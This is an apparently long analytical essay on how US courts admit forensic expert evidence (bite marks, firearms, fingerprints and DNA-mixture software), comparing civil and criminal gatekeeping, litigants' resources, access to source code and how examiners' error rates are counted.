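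In *Starks v. City of Waukegan et al* (2015), Judge Gary Feinerman called the data on bite marks "damning". He cited a 1999 workshop where experts tried to match four bite marks to seven dental models and produced 63.5% false positives. He thought it "doubtful" that bite-mark analysis would satisfy Rule 702 in a federal trial.

Four months later, Florida judge Kimberly Fernandez admitted bite-mark evidence in a criminal case, *State v. O'Connell*, under a state rule with the same wording as the federal one. In her order, quoted in *Dodging Daubert to Admit Bite Mark Evidence* (2017), she accepted that there were few studies of the method's accuracy and no statistics on how often people's teeth share the same features. But she called the method a "comparison-based science", for which the lack of studies was "not an accurate indicator of its reliability".

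A footnote in her order mentioned a study with a 63% error rate. She dated it to 1989, so she may have misdated the 1999 workshop or meant another study. Neither judge explained what the figure was a percentage of. It could be the share of the examiners' matches that were wrong or the share of innocent candidates they wrongly matched, which can differ greatly.

Whichever it was, a 63% error rate is a reason to doubt the method. Excusing a new technique because nobody has measured its errors is lenient, but Fernandez had a measured error rate to consider, apparently a terrible one, and gave it no weight.

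She took her reasoning from a 2012 Texas decision that classed bite-mark comparison as a "soft science" and applied a less demanding test. Texas has since become the only American jurisdiction to bar bite-mark evidence, according to the American Bar Association's *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony*. The Florida Second District Court of Appeal issued a one-word opinion, "Affirmed," in *Kara Allya O'Connell v. State of Florida* (2019), which appears to be the appeal in the Florida case.

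However, the pair is a weak test of whether civil and criminal courts treat such evidence differently. Feinerman was deciding whether Starks had enough evidence to go to trial against the dentists, and nobody had asked him to admit or exclude a bite-mark expert. His comment on Rule 702 did not settle whether Starks could go to trial, and it applied to any federal trial, criminal or civil. The two judges also worked in different court systems, and Feinerman noted that state courts regularly accepted bite-mark evidence.

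Starks also lost his claims against the dentists. To show that they had violated his constitutional rights, he had to prove that they had deliberately falsified their analysis, and Feinerman found no evidence that they had done more than get it wrong. The method's unreliability even counted against Starks. Feinerman compared the claim to accusing an astrologer of falsifying a horoscope, and questioned whether anyone could say that a bite-mark analysis had been falsified when the method produced so many false positives.

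Garrett and Fabricant also give an example of a stricter criminal court. In *State v. McPhaul* (2017), a North Carolina appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted testimony from a fingerprint examiner who could not explain how she had reached her conclusions in that case. But the court called the error harmless because of the other evidence against the defendant.

### The same expert before different judges

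Even within one field, some experts are much better than others. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* (2019), by the economist Eric Helland, accounts for this by following the same plaintiffs' scientific experts across multiple rulings on requests to exclude them in a series of lawsuits.

In simplified form, his model looks like this:

chance of exclusion = *a* + *b* × judge's ideology + *c* × governing law

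Each expert has their own *a*, which captures everything about the expert's testimony that stays the same from one case to the next, such as training and usual method. An expert whom every judge excludes has a high *a* and provides no evidence about ideology, so the estimate of *b* comes from experts whom some judges admit and others exclude.

Helland found that ideology played an important part in these decisions, even after he allowed for differences in the law. This is good evidence that rulings depend on the judge as well as the expert. But the method can't remove other differences between cases. An expert may have strong data about one chemical and weak data about another, or may prepare more carefully for one trial. Such differences would bias Helland's result only if weaker testimony tended to come before judges of a particular outlook, which could happen if lawyers choose where to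 sue.

His study covers only plaintiffs' experts, so it can't show whether judges treat plaintiffs worse than companies, or civil parties worse than prosecutors. Judges could disagree along ideological lines and still be fair to both sides on average. In Dioso-Villa's fire cases, the party's role still mattered after she accounted for the judge's politics, which suggests that ideology doesn't fully explain the gap between parties.

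### Whether civil strictness began with Daubert

*Federal District Court Decisions on the Admissibility of Expert Witness Testimony* (Horvath, 2020) analysed 57 toxic torts, which are lawsuits claiming that a chemical or drug caused an injury. It concluded that federal judges excluded experts as often after *Daubert* as before it, and in the same patterns. Horvath therefore disputes that *Daubert* let judges tilt toxic torts towards large companies, as critics often say it did for civil cases in general.

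According to Horvath, judges admitted experts when the claim seemed to have merit and excluded them when it looked weak, even under the older test of general acceptance. Excluding the experts allowed judges to end weak cases before trial.

This finding conflicts with the RAND study, which found signs of stricter standards across federal civil cases after *Daubert*. Both could be right, because toxic torts are a small part of civil litigation and judges may already have been strict in those cases. A sample of 57 could also miss a moderate change.

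Horvath's finding counts against blaming the *Daubert* decision for how judges treat plaintiffs. It counts less against the claim that judges treat civil and criminal experts unequally, since that inequality may be older than the decision. He did not compare toxic tort cases with prosecutions.

Horvath's account suggests how an unequal pattern could arise even if judges favored neither party. If judges form a view of the whole case and let it influence their ruling on the expert, they will be more lenient toward experts whose side already looks likely to win. That would help prosecutors, who usually have other evidence, more than plaintiffs in toxic torts. But Horvath says he cannot tell from his data what has driven judges' rulings since *Daubert*, and extending the idea to criminal cases is speculation.

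### Deaths in police custody

Evidence about deaths in police custody suggests that civil courts are harder on weak science from some parties than from others. The important division therefore may not be between civil and criminal courts.

*Excited Delirium, Policing, and the Law of Evidence* (Obasogie, 2025) examines how federal courts have treated "excited delirium", which its proponents describe as a psychiatric condition in which a person becomes so agitated that they may suddenly die. Police officers and medical examiners have used it to explain deaths that followed restraint, which can clear the officers of blame. The American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association both reject the diagnosis, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises it. Obasogie found little scientific evidence that the condition exists.

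Federal judges have nonetheless been receptive to the diagnosis. Obasogie describes courts that called the condition widely accepted, rejected direct challenges to it and relied on earlier rulings as the evidence against it grew. By his account, courts often end up treating a disputed medical idea as a legally relevant fact.

One of his examples is *Waters v. Coleman* (2015), a civil suit by the family of Alonzo Ashley, who died after a struggle with police at the Denver Zoo. Officers had tasered him several times and physically restrained him. The appeals court described his heavy sweating as a symptom of excited delirium. It held that the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits over conduct the law had not clearly forbidden. The opinion shows how readily the judges accepted the diagnosis, although they were ruling on immunity and not on whether an expert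 could testify.

Dioso-Villa suggests that uneven gatekeeping protects people with more social, political and legal power. Ashley's case fits that idea better than it fits a simple split between civil and criminal courts, because the officers were defending a civil suit and the court accepted a doubtful diagnosis that helped them. Dioso-Villa's idea is also consistent with Cooper's finding that the gap between plaintiffs and defendants disappears in intellectual property cases, where the plaintiff is often a company.

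Police officers in these suits are civil defendants, and other civil defendants also tend to do better than plaintiffs. Courts may therefore be favouring the side that does not have to prove the claim, or deferring to the police in particular, rather than favouring powerful people in general. Insurance cases can help separate these explanations, because a powerful company faces an ordinary policyholder over whether a fire was arson. Judges admitted the insurer's fire expert in four of the five such cases that Seaman cites as examples. That 80% rate is close to the 73% for civil fire experts as a whole, and five cases are too few to reveal a modest advantage. Studies that classify litigants by their resources and experience are a better test.

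### How strong the case for bias is

The claim that judges apply the same standard unequally is well supported for handwriting evidence in federal courts. The gap is large, and differences in examiners' training are unlikely to explain all of it. The support is moderate at best for fire evidence, because Dioso-Villa's result rests on 57 opinions and Seaman's comparison does not reproduce it. The bite-mark rulings show what an uneven standard would look like, but they add very little evidence of how common it is.

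"Bias" can also mean that judges favour prosecutors or companies because of who they are. The evidence for that is weaker, because favouritism and deference to precedent would produce much the same figures. Criminal courts accepted handwriting examiners long before *Daubert*, so a judge who follows earlier rulings will admit them even without wanting to help the prosecution. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving judges identical expert reports and changing only the name of the party offering them, but none of these studies did so.

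## Who can afford to challenge an expert, appeal a ruling and inspect a method

Judges who treated both sides alike could still produce unequal results, because they usually examine an expert only when somebody objects. To object effectively, a lawyer has to notice that a method is weak and then, in most cases, pay another expert to explain why.

Neufeld thinks this is where criminal cases go wrong. He writes that poor people commit most violent crimes and that their court-appointed lawyers are overworked and underfunded. He argues that *Daubert* can't improve forensic evidence unless defendants have lawyers able to invoke it, so the only real protection is to control forensic methods long before cases reach court. The Forensic Multimedia Analysis blog's *Daubert and Criminal Justice* (2012) reproduces another passage, in which he says that criminal defendants did no better in states that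 kept the older *Frye* test. That fits his argument, since changing the test doesn't help a lawyer who never invokes it. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that judges side with prosecutors whatever the test.

Suppose a judge excludes half of the unreliable experts whom a lawyer challenges with evidence from a rival expert. Prosecutors offer 100 unreliable experts, and so do injured plaintiffs suing companies. The companies' lawyers notice the problem 90 times and can always pay for a rival expert, so the judge excludes 45. Appointed defence lawyers notice it 40 times but can pay for a rival expert in only 10, so the judge excludes 5. Criminal juries then hear 95 unreliable experts and civil juries hear 55, although the judge applied the same standard in both kinds of case.

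In this example, both groups of lawyers win half the challenges they make. But in Risinger's federal counts, criminal defendants lost nearly all of theirs, while civil defendants won nearly two-thirds. A shortage of challenges alone can't explain that difference. Criminal defence lawyers might also argue their challenges less well, or judges might be more lenient towards prosecutors. In a passage that Seaman quotes, Risinger raised a third possibility, that prosecutors and companies may object only to poor evidence, while criminal defendants object to dependable evidence "as a matter of course".

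### From spotting the weakness to winning the hearing

A company facing a large claim can hire a law firm that has questioned the same kind of expert many times. An appointed lawyer may see a bite-mark comparison once in a career, and may have dozens of other clients waiting. The National Academies' 2009 report warned that lawyers and judges often lack the scientific knowledge to evaluate forensic evidence. A method can therefore be used for some time before anyone questions it. The State of New Jersey acknowledged in a brief in *State v. Caneiro* that no defendant in the state had formally challenged the DNA program STRmix, although it was already in use.

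A lawyer who does spot a problem needs an expert. Groscup and colleagues studied criminal appeals in which the parties disputed expert evidence. The defendant had no expert in two-thirds of these cases, while the prosecution had at least one in four-fifths.

The Constitution gives poor defendants some right to expert help. Oklahoma refused to pay for a psychiatrist for Glen Ake, who was on trial for murder and whose only defence was insanity. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a state must provide a psychiatrist when a poor defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Courts have disagreed about how far this right covers other kinds of expert.

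A defendant must also show why an expert is needed before the right applies. Later in 1985, in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, the Court rejected a complaint from a defendant who had asked for fingerprint and ballistics experts, because he had offered little more than an undeveloped claim that they would be useful. A defence lawyer may need to know what is wrong with a fingerprint comparison before the state will pay for an expert to examine it. A company's lawyers can hire an expert to look for problems and drop the matter if the expert finds none.

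At the hearing, the side with the better-prepared expert has an advantage. In another passage that Seaman quotes, Risinger asked readers to imagine that General Motors or Microsoft stood to lose a lot of money over whether a bite mark came from one of its employees. He thought the lawyers would have contested the evidence more thoroughly and that the results would often have been different.

Trial records of innocent people who were convicted give some support to this. Researchers found that in 82 of the trials (60%), prosecution forensic analysts gave invalid testimony, either misstating the data or drawing conclusions that no data supported. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about this testimony or obtained their own experts, as Neufeld's argument would predict. But when they did challenge the testimony, judges seldom acted, so better lawyers might not have been enough. The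 sample also includes only wrongful convictions, so it leaves out any trial in which a good challenge led to an acquittal.

### What an appeal can put right

If a federal judge excludes a prosecution expert before trial, the government can appeal immediately, without risking an acquittal first. A defendant who loses a pretrial ruling on an expert normally has to go to trial before appealing.

Most defendants never reach that point because they plead guilty, and a guilty plea usually gives up the right to appeal such a ruling. A defendant can keep the right only if the prosecution and the judge agree. In *United States v. Anderson* (Judge Bove, 2026), a Pennsylvania man charged with illegally possessing a gun made such an agreement after losing a challenge to DNA evidence. He received 78 months in prison and then lost his appeal.

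Prosecutors in the Michigan firearms case used their right to an early appeal to get a STRmix result admitted. Judge Sutton (2021) recounts in *United States v. Gissantaner* that both sides had called experts and the trial judge had appointed two more. One of the judge's experts thought STRmix was reliable in general but not in this case. The laboratory had attributed 7% of a three-person mixture, about eight or nine cells, to Daniel Gissantaner. According to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), the judge excluded the result mainly because the laboratory had not properly tested the software on samples that complex. The Sixth Circuit reversed her before a jury heard the case.

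Gissantaner's lawyer, from the federal public defender's office, did what Neufeld says appointed lawyers usually can't, and won at the hearing. Federal defenders are generally better funded than state-appointed lawyers, so the case doesn't refute Neufeld, but it suggests that money is only part of the problem. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the Sixth Circuit has been far more likely since 2010 to reverse a decision excluding an expert than one admitting one, though the sample is small. If the pattern is real, it favours whoever offers experts, which in criminal cases is mostly the prosecution.

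Even when a defendant proves an error on appeal, the conviction stands if the judges think the other evidence made the error harmless, as in the North Carolina fingerprint case. The same rule applies in civil cases, but a plaintiff often has only the expert's testimony to show that a product caused the harm. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the Supreme Court held that when an appeal court rejects a plaintiff's expert, it can end the lawsuit in the company's favour without ordering a new trial.

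Failing to object at trial makes an appeal even harder to win, since appeal courts will then usually correct only an obvious, or "plain", error. In the sample that Groscup and colleagues collected, appeal courts treated the expert as admissible in 93.2% of the plain-error cases and 65.6% of the cases where they applied ordinary deference. That gap exaggerates the effect of not objecting, because the ordinary cases include many defence experts whom trial judges had excluded, whereas the plain-error cases presumably concern prosecution experts almost entirely. The gap between the plain-error cases and prosecution experts as a whole is only eight percentage points, which could be chance given that there were just 59 plain-error cases.

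Trial judges may not worry much about appeals. *The Effects of Ideology on Federal Trial Judges' Decisions*, an analysis of rulings on experts in tort cases from 1983 to 2003, found no evidence that the prospect of reversal influenced the judges.

### Private lawyers and public defenders

Groscup and colleagues found no significant relationship between the type of lawyer a defendant had and whether the expert was admissible, either at trial or after appeal. Private lawyers represented 538 of the defendants (77.6%) and public defenders represented 113 (16.3%). If money were decisive, the defendants who hired their own lawyers should have done better. The researchers concluded that, on this subject at least, popular fears about public defenders may be unfounded.

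But data from appeals could easily hide a difference. Suppose private lawyers and public defenders each face 100 weak prosecution experts. The private lawyers challenge 60 and persuade the judge to exclude 20. The public defenders challenge 10 and persuade the judge to exclude 2. If juries convict everyone and every defendant appeals the rulings he lost, the appeals will involve 40 experts challenged by private lawyers and 8 challenged by public defenders. The trial judge admitted all 48, so both kinds of lawyer look equally unsuccessful in the appeals data, although the private lawyers kept out ten times as many experts.

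The study's categories also don't match Neufeld's complaint, which is about appointed lawyers. Groscup and colleagues compared private attorneys with public defenders, but courts often appoint private attorneys, so they may have counted some appointed lawyers as privately hired. Their figure of 77.6% looks too high to be the share of defendants who paid for a lawyer, since most people charged with serious crimes can't afford one.

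Public defenders may also be as good at challenging forensic evidence as private lawyers. A large public defender's office sees the same forensic methods repeatedly and can use the same briefs and experts in many cases. The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, helped to expose a faulty DNA program that prosecutors had used in thousands of cases. A private lawyer with one such client would have struggled to do the same.

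### Parties who go to court again and again

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that courts tend to favour repeat players, meaning parties such as prosecutors' offices and large companies that fight many similar cases. Repeat players can spread the cost of an expert over all of those cases. They can also choose which cases to take to a ruling. A company can settle a lawsuit that seems likely to produce a damaging ruling and fight one it expects to win, and a prosecutor can offer a plea bargain rather than risk a ruling against a new technique. Someone who goes to court only once has no other cases to share the cost or to choose from.

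Researchers tested this idea on a random sample of 811 rulings by federal trial judges from 2015 to 2018. Their sample is better than the older counts of published opinions because it comes from DaubertTracker, a database that includes many opinions missing from the usual legal databases. The researchers ranked parties on eight levels, with individuals at the bottom, companies in the middle and the federal government at the top. They then subtracted the rank of the party defending the expert from the rank of the party seeking to exclude the expert.

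The party with the greatest advantage in rank had a 35% chance of getting the expert excluded completely and a 40% chance of having the challenge refused outright. For the party with the greatest disadvantage, the chances were 13% and 65%. These estimates are adjusted for the area of law, the region, the judge's gender and the side that offered the expert.

One sentence in the article almost certainly has two labels swapped. It gives 52% as the share of requests that judges granted in full and 24% as the share they denied. If judges had granted 52% in full, the model should not have predicted success rates between 13% and 35% at every level of advantage. For evenly matched parties, the article's other figures imply that judges denied 53% of requests, partly granted 24% and fully granted 22%, which is very close to the stated shares in reverse.

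If the labels in the model were wrong, the results would mean that powerful parties do worse. Cooper's earlier sample of federal rulings makes that mistake unlikely, because judges in it denied about 53% of requests and granted about 23% in full. The error is probably in the sentence rather than the estimates.

The average also combines opposite patterns among judges. Each step up in relative rank reduced the chance of an outright refusal by about 7 percentage points before the most conservative judges, but raised it by about 6 points before the most liberal. Rank made little difference before judges in the middle. The researchers inferred each judge's ideology from the appointing president and, where relevant, the senators from the judge's state.

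Resources alone don't easily explain this, because a better expert and a better-drafted motion should help before any judge. Selective settlement doesn't easily explain it either. If companies settled the cases they expected to lose before liberal judges, the remaining cases should have been their stronger ones. Ideology is a more likely cause, and Helland also found that it affected rulings on plaintiffs' experts.

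The researchers did not record which law firms took part, so an injured person represented by a rich specialist firm is still ranked lowest. The sample also contains only rulings that began with a challenge, so it leaves out the unchallenged experts who are central to Neufeld's argument.

### Methods that the challenger cannot inspect

Some challengers also need material the other side owns, such as the source code of DNA-mixture programs like STRmix, which the developers may keep as a trade secret.

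Corey Pickett was accused of firing into a group of people in Jersey City in 2017, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Analysts could not use traditional methods to interpret the DNA on a revolver that police found along his escape route. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose TrueAllele program linked him to the gun. His lawyers asked for the program's source code before they cross-examined the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin.

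According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State v. Pickett* (2021), Cybergenetics offered a defence expert a supervised visit, during which it would film the expert and allow only handwritten notes, with an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for any breach. Perlin added that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish it. He gave this as a reason why inspection was unnecessary, but few defendants could pay an expert for that much work.

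The court ordered the company to disclose the code under a protective order, which would bar the defence from sharing it. Defence lawyers had pointed out that such orders have protected trade secrets in civil lawsuits for years. Citing *Ake*, the court said a trial is unfair if the defendant lacks "access to the raw materials integral to the building of an effective defense". But a defendant must first show a particular need for the code, which again requires an expert. Pickett's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already examined two similar programs.

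Earlier inspections influenced the judges. New Jersey's highest court had ordered the maker of a breath-testing device to disclose the device's code, and reviewers had found significant errors. In New York, a federal judge released the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, the DNA program that the Legal Aid Society had challenged. Reviewers found that the program did not work as described, and the city then stopped using it.

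The evidence about STRmix is less clear. Two software experts told the court that one coding fault had affected 60 criminal cases and that analysts had to issue new figures in 24 of them. STRmix's developers (2021) replied that some of what the court had heard about their program was incorrect. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider its decision, arguing in part that it had relied on wrong information.

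Federal courts have since been less demanding. A month after *Pickett*, Sutton wrote in *Gissantaner* that studies by people unconnected with a program's developers are helpful but "not indispensable", because peer reviewers are independent. In *United States v. Carney*, which cites *Gissantaner*, the judge treated doubts about a laboratory's testing and error rate as matters for the jury, not grounds for exclusion.

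In 2024, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Russell*. The trial judge had held no hearing on STRmix, and the appeal court ruled that this error was not harmless. The court relied largely on a draft report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The agency dropped one of the criticisms the court had cited from its final report, but still concluded that outsiders lacked enough public data to assess such programs independently.

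Bove found *Russell* unpersuasive when the Third Circuit considered TrueAllele in *Anderson* two years later. The defence in *Anderson* had also asked for the source code, and he refused the request, writing that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". Anderson's lawyers already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running the program and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five other programs and got similar answers. Bove considered it enough that the defence could have tested the program and tried to prove it wrong.

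Running the program on known mixtures will reveal a fault that affects many samples, without anyone having to read 170,000 lines of code, but it is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one sample in 1,000, a test on 300 samples will miss it about 74% of the time. Someone reading the code might find it. Outsiders who can question an AI model but not examine its internal computations face a similar limit in finding rare faults.

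The record in *Anderson* also contained little independent testing. The prosecution cited 42 studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed, and its expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of those eight. Bove considered this a subject for cross-examination.

One of Anderson's experts had already seen the source code under a protective order in another prosecution, which ended in a guilty plea. Bove held it against the defence that this expert identified no specific fault in the code, and that Anderson's lawyers had not asked the other court to relax its order so that he could discuss what he had seen. A protective order safeguards the company's secrets, but it also makes it harder for defence lawyers to use in one case what they learned in another, a restriction Cybergenetics does not face.

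## How precedent and credentials took the place of testing, and what later changed

Even a well-prepared challenge can fail if the judge accepts something other than test results as proof of reliability. Garrett and Fabricant found this repeatedly in the 229 state criminal rulings they studied. Judges rarely mentioned error rates or asked whether two examiners would reach the same answer. Only 30 of the rulings considered whether the expert had applied the method reliably in that case, although the rule requires it.

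Judges who admitted prosecution evidence tended to give reasons other than testing: earlier courts had admitted it, the examiner was experienced, other practitioners accepted the method, or the defence could raise its doubts in cross-examination. These can be worth considering, but none shows how often the method is wrong.

### Earlier courts admitted it

In *State v. Lee* (2017), a Louisiana defendant challenged a firearms examiner. His lawyers cited the National Academies' 2009 report and questioned the examiner at a long hearing. Louisiana had adopted the modern wording of Rule 702 three years earlier, but the appeals court relied on older state rulings, under which an examiner's training and experience were enough to admit the testimony.

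Garrett and Fabricant found that 41 of the 229 rulings (18%) rested chiefly on precedent. This share understates the practice, because they left out rulings that cited precedent without discussing reliability.

Precedent is a good reason to admit a method if an earlier court examined it properly, but it is hard to find a court that did so for firearms comparison. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Scurich and Tucker, 2024) traces the American rulings back to the 1870s. In 1923, the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" for a police officer to claim that a bullet came from one particular revolver. Six years later, in *Evans v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky's highest court accepted the same kind of claim from Calvin Goddard, an army major who had pioneered the use of the comparison microscope.

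The Kentucky court compared Goddard to an ordinary witness who says he smelled gasoline, rather than treating his conclusion as expert evidence, and thought cross-examination was a sufficient safeguard. Courts across the country nonetheless cited *Evans* for decades when they admitted firearms experts. In 1947, an Alabama court declined to set out the principles again because it had repeated them so often, but Garrett, Scurich and Tucker found no reasoning in its earlier opinions either.

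A long line of rulings can constrain even a judge who has doubts. In *United States v. Green* (2005), an examiner proposed to tell a Massachusetts jury that cartridge cases matched one pistol "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". Judge Nancy Gertner called this extraordinary. She still let him testify to a match, though not in those words, because every court since *Daubert* had admitted such evidence and she expected the appeals courts to overturn any other decision.

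### The examiner is experienced

A Michigan appeals court held in 2007 that a police officer's experience investigating drug trafficking was enough by itself to make his testimony reliable. Relying on experience alone may be reasonable when an officer explains how local dealers work, but it is much less reasonable when someone claims that a smudged print came from one person and nobody else.

Federal appeals courts have often accepted experience in place of testing for fingerprint evidence too. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), the Third Circuit acknowledged that nobody had properly tested fingerprint examiners' reliability. It relied on "implicit testing", meaning that examiners had done casework for many years and reported very few errors. In an earlier case, the Seventh Circuit accepted an examiner's word that the error rate was "essentially zero". According to Garrett and Fabricant,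 every federal appeals court except the Second Circuit had considered fingerprint evidence by 2018, and none had applied the reliability requirements added to Rule 702 in 2000.

Casework is a poor test because examiners seldom learn from it when they are wrong. A doctor who misdiagnoses a patient may see the patient get worse, but an examiner who makes a wrong match may see the suspect convicted, which looks like confirmation. Experience can therefore make examiners more confident without making them more accurate. Tests with known answers avoid this problem, and Garrett has argued that experts should have to pass realistic ones before they testify.

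### Other practitioners accept it

Whether a method meets the Daubert factor of general acceptance depends heavily on whose acceptance counts. *United States v. Graham* (Cullen, 2024) is a good example. A masked man robbed a convenience store in Danville, Virginia, and fired a shot into the floor. Police arrested Isaac Graham, who confessed, and found a Glock pistol in his car. Laura Hollenbeck, a state forensic scientist, compared cartridge cases under a microscope and concluded that the Glock had fired the shot.

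Graham's lawyers conceded that firearms examiners accept the method, but asked the federal judge, Thomas Cullen, to consider what other scientists think of it. Cullen refused. He noted that in *Kumho Tire* the Supreme Court suggested asking whether other engineers accept an engineer's method and whether other perfume testers accept a perfume tester's. He also warned that judges can reach whatever result they like by defining the relevant community broadly or narrowly.

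That warning is fair, but if only practitioners count, a method meets the general acceptance factor almost automatically. As a Connecticut judge pointed out in 2019, practitioners always accept the method they use, so every method would pass. Statisticians and psychologists who study how accurately people compare patterns also have relevant knowledge, and their livelihoods don't depend on whether the method is accepted.

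Cullen followed two decisions from his appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, that are hard to reconcile. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003), a criminal case, the court admitted fingerprint evidence that had "ably withstood the test of time". The dissenting judge pointed out that the government had offered no record of testing. In *Nease v. Ford Motor Co.* (2017), a civil case, the court rejected testimony from an engineer who had never tested his theory of why a pickup truck would not slow down. The Fourth Circuit may have become stricter between the two decisions, but Cullen applied both in 2024.

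### The defence can cross-examine

In *McNally v. State* (2009), a firearms examiner could not remember how he had applied his method and had not documented the steps. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the testimony reliable, citing the examiner's qualifications, and noted that the defence had exposed the memory lapse in cross-examination. But the judge is supposed to decide whether expert testimony is reliable before the jury hears it. It is also very difficult to question someone about steps he neither recorded nor remembers.

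Civil courts have also left doubts about expert testimony to the jury. In *City of Pomona v. SQM* (2014), a city's lawsuit against a company, the Ninth Circuit let the jury decide whether an expert had applied his methods correctly. So when a criminal court leaves such doubts to the jury, that isn't by itself evidence that it favours prosecutors.

When courts rely on precedent and on practitioners, a gap between civil and criminal cases is more likely. Police laboratories employ professions whose methods were used in court long before *Daubert*, but an expert who blames a new drug for a patient's illness has no such history to cite.

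### Old methods and new ones

Some courts openly exempt familiar methods. In *Day v. State* (2013), a prosecution based on shaken baby syndrome, Oklahoma's highest criminal court held that a trial judge may skip a reliability hearing when the method's reliability is "properly taken for granted". Garrett and Fabricant object that novelty mattered under the *Frye* test, but Rule 702 applies to every method, old or new. Under such exemptions, a method that entered the courts before anyone demanded tests may never have to be tested.

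New methods don't get this exemption automatically, whether the prosecution or the defence offers them. The Sixth Circuit, for example, fully examined STRmix, a DNA program offered by the prosecution.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka, charged with murdering three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a phone video of the shooting that a video editor had sharpened with AI software. An analyst for the prosecution objected that the software had added detail not in the original recording. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version under the *Frye* test, which Washington State still uses, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique.

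Excluding Puloka's video was probably the right decision, since nobody had shown that the added detail matched what happened. But McCullough and Cullen both asked whether the relevant practitioners accepted the method. This helped the prosecution in *Graham*, where a long-established profession supported the evidence, and hurt the defence in *Puloka*, where no such profession existed. A rule can therefore favour prosecutors even if judges apply it equally to everyone. Requiring test results from both sides would remove that advantage without admitting Puloka's video.

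### What scientists found out about firearms evidence

Judges did not become noticeably more sceptical of firearms evidence after *Daubert*. Garrett, Scurich and Tucker collected more than 300 written rulings on the subject. Only seven date from 1993 to 2000, and another 188 date from 2000 to 2022. More than half of the rulings came after the National Academies' 2009 report, which found too few studies to determine how reliable or repeatable the method was.

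Recent rulings are easier to find in legal databases, which explains some of the increase but probably not why so little happened in the years right after *Daubert*.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, examined the existing studies of bullet matching. In most of them, examiners received two sets of bullets and had to match one set to the other. Each match narrows the remaining choices, so an examiner can get an answer right by elimination, without comparing the bullets. In one well-known study of this type, examiners answered "inconclusive" only 8 times in 7,605 comparisons.

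The council found only one suitably designed study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, and concluded that a single study could not establish the method's validity. The researchers had sent 218 examiners 15 separate comparisons each. In ten of the 15, the cartridge cases came from different guns. Examiners wrongly reported a match in about 1% of these comparisons, but they answered "inconclusive" in 34%.

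Defence lawyers then brought more than 80 challenges that ended in written rulings, and most failed. Garrett, Scurich and Tucker count 37 rulings that limited what an examiner could say. Judges imposed such limits in at most about one in five of the 188 rulings since 2000.

The reports also took a long time to reach ordinary courtrooms. Garrett and Fabricant found that very few of the state rulings they studied cited either report, and the courts that did admitted the evidence anyway. Garrett, Scurich and Tucker think judges began to rule differently partly because defence lawyers started calling research scientists to explain what was wrong with the studies.

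### Whether "inconclusive" is a mistake

The error rate in the Ames study depends almost entirely on how one counts inconclusive answers. In 2,180 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners made about 22 false matches and gave 735 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but included in the total | 22 of 2,180 | 1.0% |
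| Left out altogether | 22 of 1,445 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 of 2,180 | 34.7% |

In *Graham*, Cullen used 1.01% and suggested that the President's council had wrongly reported 1.5%. The council's figure was higher because it had left out the inconclusive answers, not because it had made a mistake.

Cullen argued that only false matches matter, because only a false match could help convict an innocent person. The 34.7% figure does greatly overstate the danger of a false match, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not identified the wrong gun. But an innocent defendant also needs the examiner to rule out his gun, and in the Ames study examiners correctly did so only about 65% of the time.

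A low false match rate in a test may not hold in casework either. A federal judge in Oregon pointed out that examiners who know they are being tested can avoid a false match by answering "inconclusive" whenever they are unsure. In a real investigation, they may feel more pressure to give a definite answer. If the examiners in the test had called one in ten of those 735 comparisons a match, the false match rate would have been about 4.4%.

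An "inconclusive" result can also hide a known error. In a Washington, D.C. prosecution over two killings, the city's laboratory reported that one gun had fired the cartridge cases at both scenes. Independent examiners hired by the prosecutors found two guns. The laboratory's examiners looked again and agreed, but after meeting their managers they reported the result as "inconclusive". The laboratory lost its accreditation.

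A second, larger Ames study, conducted with the FBI, found false match rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. Of the 256 examiners who received materials, 173 returned them. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (Garrett, Tucker, Scurich and colleagues, 2023) highlights results that the researchers left out of the journal version. Examiners who re-examined the same items changed their conclusion in 21% to 38% of cases, and two examiners who looked at the same items disagreed in 32% to 69% of cases.

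Prosecutors in *Graham* replied that most of these disagreements were between different kinds of inconclusive answer, and Cullen accepted this. That makes the figures less alarming, but two examiners can both answer "inconclusive" while leaning in opposite directions, because one kind means that the marks partly agree and another that they partly disagree.

Cullen also reasoned that a second examiner's check reduces the error rate from about 1% to about 0.01%. That calculation is correct only if the two examiners' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the first examiner compares 10,000 pairs from different guns and wrongly matches 100. If the mistakes are unrelated, the second examiner will repeat about one of them. But guns made with the same worn tool can leave very similar marks, which could mislead both examiners. If the second examiner repeats half of the mistakes, 50 false matches remain,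 and the error rate is 0.5%.

### How the profession answers its critics

Firearms examiners say that the President's council consisted of outsiders who did not understand the work. A committee of firearms specialists published a list of what it considered errors and omissions in the council's summaries of their studies. The prosecutors in *Graham* also argued that the council's preferred study design was arbitrary.

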